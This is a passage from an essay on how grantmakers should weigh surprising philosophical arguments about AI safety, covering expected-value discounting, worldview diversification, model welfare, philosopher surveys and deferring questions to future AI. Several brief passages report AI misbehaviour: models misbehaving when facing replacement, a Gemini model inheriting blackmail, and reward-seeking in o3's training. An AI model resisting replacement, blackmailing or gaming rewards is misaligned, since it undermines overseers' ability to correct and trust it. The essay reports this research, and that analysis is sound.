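This adjustment heavily discounts extravagant promises. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone promises X units of good in an estimate whose standard error is also X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a promise of 10 and 0.01 for a promise of 100, so a mugger who raises the offer from 10 to 100 makes it less attractive.

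### When the prior has fat tails

These results depend heavily on the shape of the prior. If the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a project worth 100 is so improbable that almost any other explanation of the estimate is more likely. But some projects may be exceptional. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the new project belongs to a class with the same average but a standard deviation of 100. The prior then has fat tails, meaning extreme values are much more likely than on a bell curve.

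| Error in the estimate of 100 | Adjusted estimate, normal prior | Adjusted estimate, fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.04 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 99 |

With the fat-tailed prior, reducing the error from 50 to 10 changes the conclusion. An ordinary project would almost never get an estimate of 100 with an error that small, so this one is almost certainly exceptional.

But estimates can go badly wrong too. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that whoever made the estimate blundered, making its error 100 instead of 10. The high estimate is then as likely to come from a blunder about an ordinary project as from an exceptional project, and the adjusted estimate falls from 99 to about 50. If the chance of a blunder is 50%, the adjusted estimate falls to about 2.4. So the result depends on whether exceptional projects are more common than serious mistakes. For a new argument in anthropics or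 infinite ethics, a 1% chance of a serious mistake seems much too low.

Toby Ord objected, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, that neither a normal prior nor the related log-normal prior fits cases like the mugger's. Karnofsky replied that most of his argument didn't depend on the exact distribution. That is true of his general advice to trust rough estimates less, but the size of the discount depends heavily on the distribution.

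Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, shows another limit. Suppose half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, and you can't tell which is which. Whenever you think you have met the more honest kind, the chance that the mugger is honest is on average about half what you think. You should therefore refuse an offer that seems worth 1.5 times the contents of your wallet, but still accept one that seems worth 100 times the contents.

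Larger errors in an estimate can justify a larger discount, but in Russell's models the discount is always finite, so a large enough promised payoff outweighs it. Karnofsky's formula avoids this only because it assumes that the error grows with the promised payoff. Discounting therefore makes overconfident estimates less dangerous in practice, but it does not solve the theoretical problem of fanaticism.

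Beckstead found a different problem in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky's later attempt to formalise cluster thinking. Suppose one model estimates a project's value at 1,000, with an error of 10, and another estimates it at 10,000, with an error of 100. Weighting them by precision gives about 1,089, far outside both models' error ranges. When two models conflict this badly, at least one is wrong, and it is better to find out which than to average them.

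### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are right on average, the one we choose for being the highest tends to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by an average of 0.85. With 100 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.5.

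The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ in value, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their other figures in 2007. The disappointment is worst when a few estimates are much rougher than the rest. Suppose ten projects are each worth 1 unit, and we can estimate nine of them to within about 0.1 but the tenth only to within about 10. The tenth will have the highest estimate nearly half the time, and when it does, we will overrate it by about 8 units.

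This is a serious problem for people who look for the most important argument in philosophy. They may read dozens of arguments, each with a rough estimate of what is at stake, and give most attention to the one with the largest estimate. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons have the same problem, since a donor who considers several charities without calculating anything is also choosing the best of several uncertain options.

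Shrinking every estimate towards a suitable prior removes the optimizer's curse. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article the following year. This technique uses the results for a whole group of options to estimate how much the options really vary, and so how far to shrink each estimate.

This method works best when there are many comparable options. A charity evaluator can compare hundreds of health programmes, but nobody has a list of a hundred past arguments about simulations with the right answers. Karnofsky accepted that people can reasonably disagree about which comparison group to use, even for charities. Amodei added that the formula was mainly meant to show that rough estimates mislead, and that it would be much harder to use for a real calculation.

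### Dividing the money between worldviews

A foundation can divide its money to avoid relying entirely on one uncertain estimate. Open Philanthropy practices what it calls "worldview diversification", putting substantial resources behind each of several worldviews that its staff find plausible. A worldview here combines moral values, factual beliefs and opinions about method.

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* gives two main reasons. The first is that the best opportunities in any one area run out. He guesses that in areas such as AI risk, giving ten times as much might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best one does five times as much good with a given sum as each of the others. Call the good that one of the others does with a tenth of the budget 1 unit. Then

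everything on the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10

an equal share for each: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14

Dividing the money is better here, but it would be worse if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky says this argument holds only when the worldviews have roughly similar expected value. It therefore doesn't apply for someone who believes preventing extinction does a billion times as much good as anything else.

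The second reason is meant for worldviews that have no common measure. Karnofsky imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will spend some of it on the others' priorities. On his guess about diminishing returns, someone who gets the money and keeps only a tenth for their own cause gives up about half of the good they could have done by their own standards. They would gain far more than that if someone else got the money.

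Open Philanthropy explained in January 2018 why a common measure is hard to find. Suppose, to use round numbers, that we have 50% credence that one human's welfare counts for as much as that of 100 chickens, and 50% that it counts for as much as that of a million. If we measure in human units, a chicken is worth either 0.01 or 0.000001, for an average of about 0.005, so one human counts for about 200 chickens. If we measure in chicken units, a human is worth either 100 or 1,000,000, for an average of about 500,000. Both results follow from the same beliefs, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500, and there is no agreed principle for choosing between them.

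The calculation that assigned a whole budget to a worldview with 10% credence has the same weakness. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but thought the lack of a clear principle should make people hesitate.

### Whether the split is arbitrary

The obvious objection to dividing the money is that nobody can say what the shares should be. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to give half or more of its money to longtermist work and something like 10% to straightforward charity, and said the details would require many "deep judgment calls". The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, lists four worldviews in its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, and acknowledges that there is no precise formula for balancing them. Its staff mostly allocate money according to how credible they find each worldview overall.

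The philosophers Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that donors already use something like this approach to distribute billions of dollars, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. They defend it by appealing to bargaining between moral theories. Plant had earlier argued in the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* that bargaining would justify something like worldview diversification, whereas maximising expected value across theories pushes people towards a fanatical longtermism.

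Sempere (2023) shows in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed shares can also waste money. As an invented example, suppose another $1 million would do 10 units of good for health or 2 for animals this year, and 2 for health or 10 for animals next year. A foundation that moves $1 million from animals to health this year, and $1 million from health to animals next year, gains 8 units for each cause. A foundation that keeps fixed yearly shares misses this gain, which is an improvement under both worldviews.

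Letting the worldviews trade would fix this, but Sempere objects that the terms would depend on bargaining skill. He would prefer funders to estimate how much they value each kind of good and compare every grant directly. That would be more consistent, but it requires a common measure, which Open Philanthropy doubts exists. Sempere also accepts that estimates for speculative longtermist work are still very rudimentary.

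Open Philanthropy planned for some flexibility. Each share of the money would have its own standard for deciding whether to spend now or save, and the foundation liked the idea of making exceptions for outstanding opportunities. Suppose a grant for a rare disease would do 1,000 times as much good as the usual health grant but, by the foundation's best estimate, less than half as much as animal welfare work. A foundation that made exceptions would fund the grant rather than turn it down based on that estimate alone.

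Cotra told 80,000 Hours about another adjustment. Suppose the supporters of three worldviews each received a third of the money before learning anything about the world, then learned that asteroids were the only threat to humanity, with a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction. The longtermists would probably have agreed in advance to give up most of their share in a world that safe, in return for a larger share in a dangerous one. Cotra found the idea compelling but didn't want to rely on it much, because the terms depend on what each group would have expected beforehand. For example, nobody knows whether the universe has more stars than we should have expected.

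The exact shares are somewhat arbitrary. But this is a weaker objection than it seems, because funding only one worldview also requires an arbitrary choice of scale, and a mistake there does much more harm. A foundation that gives AI safety 40% when the ideal share was 60% still funds the best projects, while one that uses the wrong scale to choose a single cause may give AI safety nothing.

Diversification hasn't kept AI spending low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field more than doubled in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The main reasons were signs that transformative AI might arrive soon and the prospect of more donors entering the field. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also described a recent $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's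 recommendations, and a funder who backed only the largest estimate would not have made both commitments.

Karnofsky recommends diversification only for large funders. Someone who gives $100,000 a year won't exhaust the best opportunities in any cause, and neither will a single researcher. They can pick one cause, since other people will work on the rest.

### A cheap precaution: model welfare

Some decisions are easier because acting on the surprising argument requires giving up very little. One example is model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally. Its central premise, that a language model could have such experiences, is extremely contested.

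Anthropic began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its chat app if a user persistently demanded harmful content or was abusive. In tests before release, Opus 4 had tended to avoid harmful tasks and had shown apparent signs of distress when users pressed it for harmful material. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and that it was looking for steps with little downside in case they did.

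In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, that some users were attached to older models, and that researchers might want to study them.

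A sequence thinker could multiply a small chance that models suffer by billions of conversations and conclude that model welfare matters more than anything else Anthropic does. A cluster thinker would not, because they limit the weight of any single argument. But even an argument with limited weight can be enough to decide a question when there are few reasons on the other side. If models don't suffer, Anthropic has lost very little by letting them end conversations, because users can start a new one straight away and Anthropic told the models not to use the feature when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others.

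Another reason for these steps was that they could be reversed. Anthropic can remove the feature whenever it likes, and it can delete stored weights later, whereas nobody can recover weights that have been deleted. The case would be much weaker for an expensive or permanent step. Storing an old model is cheap, but keeping every old model running for the public would cost more with each release, and giving models legal rights would be hard to undo.

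The critics' best point is that the steps have bigger downsides than they appear to. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous because it would encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. He expected this to worsen delusions and unhealthy attachments, and to start a divisive campaign for AI rights. The philosopher Jonathan Birch welcomed the public debate that Anthropic's feature would prompt, but warned that the feature might mislead some users about what they were talking to.

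A mistaken public belief is much harder to correct than a software feature is to remove. This seems a good reason for companies to describe such steps carefully, but a weaker reason not to keep old weights, which most users will never notice. A step's low price doesn't justify it on its own, either. Philosophers can think of thousands of beings that might suffer, and a company that took a cheap precaution for each would soon be spending a lot. Anthropic could at least cite some behaviour by its models, although a model trained on human writing might show signs of distress without feeling anything.

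### True surprises that the rules would dismiss

The main objection to all these rules is that some surprising arguments are true, and the true ones may matter more than everything else on the list. Robert Wiblin raised this with Karnofsky in a comment on the essay about cluster thinking. In his example, we believe the solar system is all there is, and a charity working on space settlement already gets the highest possible mark for potential impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than we thought. The charity's mark can't go any higher, so our decision stays the same.

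Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails when the most is at stake, so it could improve the typical decision and still do less good on average. Beckstead raised a similar worry about everyday decisions. Several solid but minor reasons, such as company policy and good manners, shouldn't outweigh one uncertain reason to think an act could cause a nuclear meltdown.

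Karnofsky denied that his method sacrifices the average result for the typical one. He thought an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged after the discovery about the universe, depending on the details. This answer is reasonable for the space charity, where a bigger universe increases the possible benefit but doesn't make the research more likely to help. It works less well for the meltdown, because a few minutes of checking might prevent a disaster, and under a good rule we should at least check.

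Karnofsky argues that supporters of a sandboxed argument should do more than show that it contains no obvious mistake. They should make it more robust by finding better evidence for its weakest estimates and looking for separate arguments that lead to the same conclusion. He says he first resisted several ideas, including some longtermists' views about the worst global risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He took them more seriously once he learned how much work had gone into them. The first item in his *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) is the risk from advanced AI.

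He also thinks it is worth making limited bets on promising ideas that are probably wrong in their current form, as long as the bets help people test and improve those ideas and don't crowd out better ones. For example, suppose one in 100 surprising arguments is right, acting on an argument costs $100 million, and a $1 million study can tell whether it is right. Acting on all 100 would cost $10 billion. Studying them all and then acting on the right one would cost $200 million.

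This plan works only if the study can give an answer. Researchers have made parts of the argument for AI risk more robust, for example by measuring how reward-seeking grew during o3's training. No similar experiment could show whether SIA is the right rule for anthropic reasoning, and Cotra gave up on estimating the size of the future because reaching firm conclusions would have taken too much work. A funder who waits for robustness will therefore favour testable arguments, and may leave a true but untestable one in the sandbox indefinitely.

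## What expert disagreement says about a contested premise

A funder who can't test a premise can still ask what specialists think of it. In late 2020 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academics 100 philosophical questions in the PhilPapers survey. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those invited. Three of the questions bear on arguments that might redirect AI safety research.

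### How divided philosophers are

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

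In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? SIA gives one-third, and SSA, as people usually apply it, gives one-half.

The third question is which approach to ethics is right. Consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, judges acts by their consequences. The specialists' figures below come from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the answers down by field.

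| Question | All respondents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 31% one box, 39% both (1,071 people) | Decision theorists: 21% one box, 73% both (48 people) |
| Sleeping Beauty | 28% one-third, 19% one-half (429 people) | Decision theorists: 54% one-third, 8% one-half (13 people) |
| Ethics | 31% consequentialism (1,741 people) | Normative ethicists: 32% consequentialism (132 people) |

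The specialists in the last two rows come from a narrower group of mostly leading departments. Many respondents took no side. On Sleeping Beauty, 40% of those who answered were undecided, and 702 people skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The ethics question allowed more than one answer, and only 21% chose consequentialism alone.

None of these questions matches a premise exactly. Someone can take one box without accepting EDT, because one-boxing also follows from functional decision theory. The case for reducing existential risk depends on giving substantial weight to extra good lives, which doesn't require consequentialism. The simulation argument assumes that simulated people are conscious, but the closest question was whether some future AI systems are, and 39% of respondents leaned towards yes and 27% towards no.

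A share of votes isn't a probability, either. Among the philosophers who chose a side on Newcomb's problem, 44% were one-boxers. Suppose each of them had an independent 51% chance of being right. Two-boxing won by 84 votes, so the odds in its favour would be

(0.51 / 0.49)⁸⁴ ≈ 29 to 1

If each philosopher had a 49% chance of being right, the odds would be 29 to 1 the other way. Philosophers' votes are far from independent, because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, and nobody knows how reliable they are on such questions. Using 44% as a credence is therefore only a rough way of saying that the field is split.

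### Whether to move towards the people who disagree

Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets a share of $36 and the other gets $39. Philosophers call the friends epistemic peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

On the conciliatory view, both friends should become much less confident, because each has as much reason to suspect their own sum as the other's. The strictest version gives a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, so someone who is 90% confident in a premise and meets a peer who is 10% confident should move to about 50%. On the steadfast view, it can be reasonable to stay at 90%. A friend's wrong answer doesn't change the figures on the bill, and someone who reasoned well from good evidence may be justified in trusting the result.

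Philosophers disagree about the conciliatory view itself, so people who hold it seem obliged to lose confidence in it. The steadfast view is hard to apply, because the friend who made the mistake also feels sure they added correctly. In the survey, 70% of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% thought they can't. If the 70% are right, a peer's disagreement needn't be a sign that you made a mistake. But a funder would still have no reason to prefer their own reasonable credence to somebody else's.

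It also matters how we decide who is a peer. The blog post's author, an openly opinionated one-boxer, calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and ranks other fields by how much less they favour two-boxing. The author later praises decision theorists for their answers on whether a person could survive being copied onto a computer, which are close to the author's own. Anyone who consistently judged expertise by agreement with their own answers would never count someone who disagreed as a peer. A fairer test would use something other than the disputed answer, such as a person's record on questions that have since been settled.

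### When a survey changes the decision

Suppose a grantmaker is 90% confident that one-boxing is right and has $1 million, which would do 2 units of good elsewhere. The money could fund training data to steer AI systems away from CDT, which would do 4 units of good if one-boxing is right and none if it is wrong. Or it could fund tests of whether AI systems can spot bad arguments about decision theory, which would do 4 units if one-boxing is right and 3 if it is wrong, because that skill is useful either way.

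| Credence in one-boxing | Training data | Test of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the grantmaker's own) | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 44% (all philosophers who chose a side) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 22% (decision theorists who chose a side) | 0.9 | 3.2 |

A grantmaker who keeps their own estimate could fund either project. One who adopts the survey figure could still fund the test but should reject the training data, which at that figure does less good than the alternative use of the money. One who gives equal weight to their own view and the profession's would arrive at an estimate of 67%. The training data would then be worth 2.7 units, enough to justify funding it.

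If the stakes were large enough, the survey would not affect the funding decision. If the training data did 1,000 units of good when one-boxing is right, it would be worth funding at any credence above 0.2%, and no realistic poll of philosophers would lower a credence that far.

A survey figure has less effect on an argument that was already doubtful for other reasons. The earlier estimate of 26% for all six premises behind ECL assumed 80% credence in EDT. Using 44% instead lowers the estimate to about 14%, and using 22% lowers it to about 7%.

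### Who becomes an expert

Decision theorists know more about Newcomb's problem than other philosophers do, which is a reason to give their answer extra weight. But people who found the standard theory unconvincing may have been less likely to become decision theorists.

Philosophy of religion shows how large this effect could be. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post on selection among experts, reports that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. PhilPeople gives 19% for all respondents in 2020. One explanation is that the arguments for God's existence are good and most philosophers haven't studied them. Another is that religious people are more likely to choose the subject. If 19% of philosophers start out as theists and these are ten times as likely as the rest to specialise in religion, the share of theists among specialists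 will be

(0.19 × 10) / (0.19 × 10 + 0.81) ≈ 70%

even if nobody ever changes their mind. The survey can't tell us which explanation is right. For that we would need to know what the specialists believed before they began.

The post argues that this selection would happen even among perfectly rational experts who started from the same assumptions. They would come across different evidence, and those whose evidence favoured a field's premises would have more reason to enter it. A reader objected that rational people who know each other to be rational should end up agreeing. The author replied that this would require them to share every belief faster than they formed new ones.

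The economist Philip Trammell describes a related process in *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* People hear a surprising claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and listen to a first round of arguments for it. How compelling the arguments seem depends partly on how strong they are and partly on luck. People who aren't impressed leave. The rest explain their remaining objections, hear a second round, and again leave or stay. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim.

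Suppose 1,000 people hear a worthless argument over three rounds of discussion. Each round persuades half of those still listening and the rest leave, so 125 convinced people remain. If the argument were good and each round persuaded 80%, 512 would remain. Everyone who stayed agrees in both cases, so we can't use their agreement to judge the argument. Knowing how many left would help a lot, but there is rarely a record of people who lose interest after one conversation.

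The same thing has probably happened with AI risk. People who found the early arguments silly mostly moved on, while those who found them plausible spent years improving them. This may help explain why, as Swoboda and colleagues observed, critics have mostly replied in interviews and opinion pieces. It also weakens the common complaint that sceptics haven't read the literature. People who don't believe in homeopathy usually haven't read its literature either, and *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* points out that a homeopath would probably sound better informed in a debate.

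Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is less likely to take a job building it, so a survey of engineers may understate the worry. Selection also doesn't show that an argument is bad, since true claims attract believers too. The best evidence comes from people who study an argument for some reason other than finding it plausible, such as being paid to. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament come close to this. They debated AI risk with specialists for months and hardly changed their views, so engaging with the arguments doesn't reliably produce belief.

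### Refusing to be persuaded

A funder might decide to stop following such arguments altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a limited form of that response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The case seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He went on to read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should trust the professors.

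We can put his reasoning in terms of odds:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

If true and false arguments in some field are equally likely to convince you, being convinced should not change how likely you think a claim is. If 90% of true arguments and 30% of false ones convince you, being convinced triples the odds, so a claim you thought 5% likely rises to about 14%.

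Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent argument against the simulation argument, the doomsday argument or Pascal's mugging, but has also never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. He approves of this restraint and compares it to that of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people follow strange arguments, because nobody else would discover that a basic belief is wrong.

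The advice works well for ancient history because there is a consensus to fall back on. It is less useful for Sleeping Beauty, where the most common response among philosophers is to be undecided. Falling back on ordinary opinion is also risky. A law student who commented on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The Supreme Court upheld it with only one justice dissenting.

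Carlsmith partly agrees with Alexander. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he says the policy is reasonable for people who know that anyone smart and confident can persuade them. He himself tries to notice which ideas he has examined closely enough for his own verdict to be informative. He once treated the simulation argument as something worth learning more about, and didn't let it overturn his worldview. Having since written a paper on it, he thinks he would have found any obvious flaw. He still doesn't know what to do about the conclusion, and he doesn't think other people should necessarily take his word for it. He wrote his report on power-seeking AI partly for the same reason, to examine the argument for himself.

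This is a better policy than believing or ignoring every argument, but few grantmakers can spend months on each one. Those who try are most likely to spend that time on the arguments that already appeal to them.

### Conclusions that suit us

An easier way out is to accept a radical argument and then conclude that it supports what you were already doing. Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, calls this "suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

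Oliver could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If there are 100 places to give and their effects on art and welfare are unrelated, the best one for art has a 1% chance of being the best for welfare. The chance is higher if the two usually go together, but even then the best by one standard is rarely the best by another, just as the fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players. It is more likely that Oliver likes opera and has found a new reason to support it.

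Lewis saw the same pattern among effective altruists. Some became convinced that the far future matters most, then concluded that the charities they already supported, which fight poverty or help animals, were the best way to improve it. They argued that direct work on the far future was too speculative, but seldom checked whether the long-run effects of their own charities were any less speculative. Lewis admits he made such arguments about poverty, and doubts that he decided to stay in medicine on the merits.

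An AI safety researcher who accepts evidential cooperation or infinite ethics but leaves their research plan unchanged should be equally suspicious. The grantmaker's test of reasoning is broadly useful, so it isn't surprising that it was worth funding whether or not one-boxing is right, but it would be surprising if it were the best possible project either way. Lewis also suggests checking which idea people encountered first. If people who heard about the far future first rarely choose poverty charities for its sake, then those who do choose them for that reason are probably defending an earlier commitment.

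### Which premises people dispute about AI risk

The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse the case for existential risk from AI as an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone can reject either premise and accept the other, so a survey of overall opinions about AI risk doesn't show which premise people disagree about.

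Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for disputed premises in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including some unstated ones. They then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled all their other disagreements.

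| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

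Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views. Value judgements are also easy to miss, since guests left over 40% of them unstated and the models had to infer them. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues add that months of direct debate between opposing experts had already pointed to the same sources of disagreement, but hadn't brought the two sides much closer.

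Evidence can at least narrow disputes about causes and forecasts, but not the choice between SIA and SSA. These disputes also affect how a funder should combine experts' opinions. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that AI will become extremely powerful and 10% confident that it would then destroy humanity, while Ben's figures are the reverse. Each puts the risk at 9%, so a survey of their conclusions would show agreement. But averaging their credences in each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50% = 25%, nearly three times either person's estimate.

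If Ana is the authority on AI progress and Ben is the authority on whether people could control AI, we should use her figure for the first premise and his for the second, which gives a risk of 81%. If their expertise is the other way round, the risk is 1%.

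## Whether to leave the question to later people or to AI

A funder who can't test an argument and finds the experts split on it can also leave it for later. Future people may know much more about decision theory and the size of the universe, and AI may help them find out. Waiting is sensible if the question will still be open when they take it up and nobody has to act on an answer before then.

### Wisdom longtermism

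Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of caring about the far future. Welfare longtermism focuses on the wellbeing of the finite number of people who might live in the part of the universe we can reach. Wisdom longtermism focuses on reaching a wise and capable civilisation, which can then work out what else matters. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he treats welfare longtermism as a lower bound on how much the future matters, and thinks it may matter more if infinities or acausal influence turn out to be important.

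This view requires few philosophical commitments. For example, we don't need to choose between SIA and SSA to know that a pandemic that killed everyone would also end the inquiry. Wiblin adds that the view favours a stable world with little conflict, in which people keep their options open.

Carlsmith also thinks that working on these questions now may be wasted effort. He compares it to digging a hole by hand while a bulldozer is on its way, an image from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If AI makes philosophers 50 times as productive in ten years, a year of work on infinite ethics today will save them about a week. That year of work is worthwhile mainly if it improves a decision that people have to make before then.

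Nearly all strange arguments could matter, so Carlsmith applies a stricter test. He asks whether the argument suggests doing something that seems better than letting future people deal with it. He would have a few people look for arguments that pass.

Carlsmith acknowledges that waiting is risky. He compares ignoring a question to staying home on election day, because the outcome still arrives but without your influence. Our descendants may learn too late that we should have been doing something else. They may also survive without becoming wise, or become wise but not act on their wisdom. Carlsmith says a rigorous case for his approach would need estimates of how good different futures would be, and he doesn't claim to have made that case.

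### When waiting fails

Waiting goes wrong in at least three situations. People may make an irreversible choice first, for example by settling other galaxies under rules that nobody can later change. Early AI systems may adopt a view that their successors inherit. A person or an AI may also make a commitment designed to be hard to undo. Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to the future but makes an exception for rash commitments.

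The researchers who wanted to steer AI away from causal decision theory feared that early systems would drift into it and pass it on to their successors.

There is some evidence that models can inherit traits by accident. A version of Gemini, for example, picked up blackmail from its teacher model. Using a different teacher got rid of the behaviour, so the inheritance wasn't permanent. Developers also still choose the training data and replace their models often. A drift towards CDT would become hard to reverse if AI systems took over the training of their successors, or if nobody checked for it.

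Even a high risk of lock-in doesn't automatically justify acting now. Let c be a grantmaker's credence that CDT is wrong, and k the chance that AI settles on CDT permanently before anyone learns more. Suppose that the right theory is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing, that steering AI away from CDT now would certainly work, and that later people would find the right answer 90% of the time. Then

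steering now = 100 × c

waiting = 100 × [(1 − k) × 0.9 + k × (1 − c)]

The credences below are the earlier grantmaker's, the philosophers', and the average of the two. A vote for one-boxing counts as a vote against CDT.

| Credence that CDT is wrong | Value of steering now | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | never |
| 67% | 67 | k is below 40% |
| 44% | 44 | always |

At 44%, CDT is more likely to be right than wrong, so waiting is better even if lock-in is certain. Supporters of ECL would object that more is at stake if CDT is wrong, which would favour steering. This objection depends on comparing stakes across two decision theories, and that comparison is disputed.

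All three grantmakers can agree on trying to lower k, the chance of lock-in. At a credence of 67%, cutting it from 50% to 10% raises the value of waiting from about 62 to 84, well above the value of steering. To do this, researchers could test each new model for drift, and developers could stop early systems from making binding commitments. This part of the acausal programme passes Carlsmith's test much more easily than choosing a decision theory for AI does.

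### The argument from philosophical difficulty

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that the rest can safely wait. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, so avoiding an ordinary AI disaster isn't enough. Dai lists five ways this could happen:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
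2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before settling space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking. This is often called the long reflection.
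5. AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts its users' correction, and enough users care about philosophy to get the answers eventually, without a disaster in the meantime.

Dai thinks competition and the difficulty of coordinating make it hard to complete any of these five routes without something going wrong. One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination, since there may be a sixth. Dai replied that the list contained only the routes people had found so far, and that finding only difficult ones is some evidence that the problem is difficult.

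Several difficult routes can together offer a fair chance of success. If each of the five had an independent 15% chance of working, there would be a 56% chance that at least one worked. The real figure would probably be lower, because competition between companies could make several fail at once.

Another reader raised the more serious objection that happy lives for our descendants might not require much philosophy, even if the best possible future does. Dai accepted that we had a significant chance of getting lucky this way but didn't want to rely on it. For someone who counts a world of happy people as success, Dai's argument is a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but it doesn't show that we will fail without it.

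Christiano gave Dai a related reply in a separate discussion. He tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", though he did expect some harm from errors such as bargaining badly or misjudging how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed. He rejected the older idea that people must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before they build AI, and he thought we should treat metaphilosophy and AI control as separate problems.

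Christiano's estimate supports waiting, but perhaps not for long. A subjective century is a century as the thinkers experience it, so an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would get through one in a year. His exception for bargaining overlaps with Finnveden's worry about commitments. So the two agree fairly well with Dai about which mistakes could do serious harm, and disagree more about how much else has to be right from the start.

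### Whether a corrigible AI could do the philosophy

The fifth route is the most popular way to wait. The writer of an alignment newsletter was most optimistic about this route, though very unsure, and expected enough of the people overseeing AI to care about getting these questions right.

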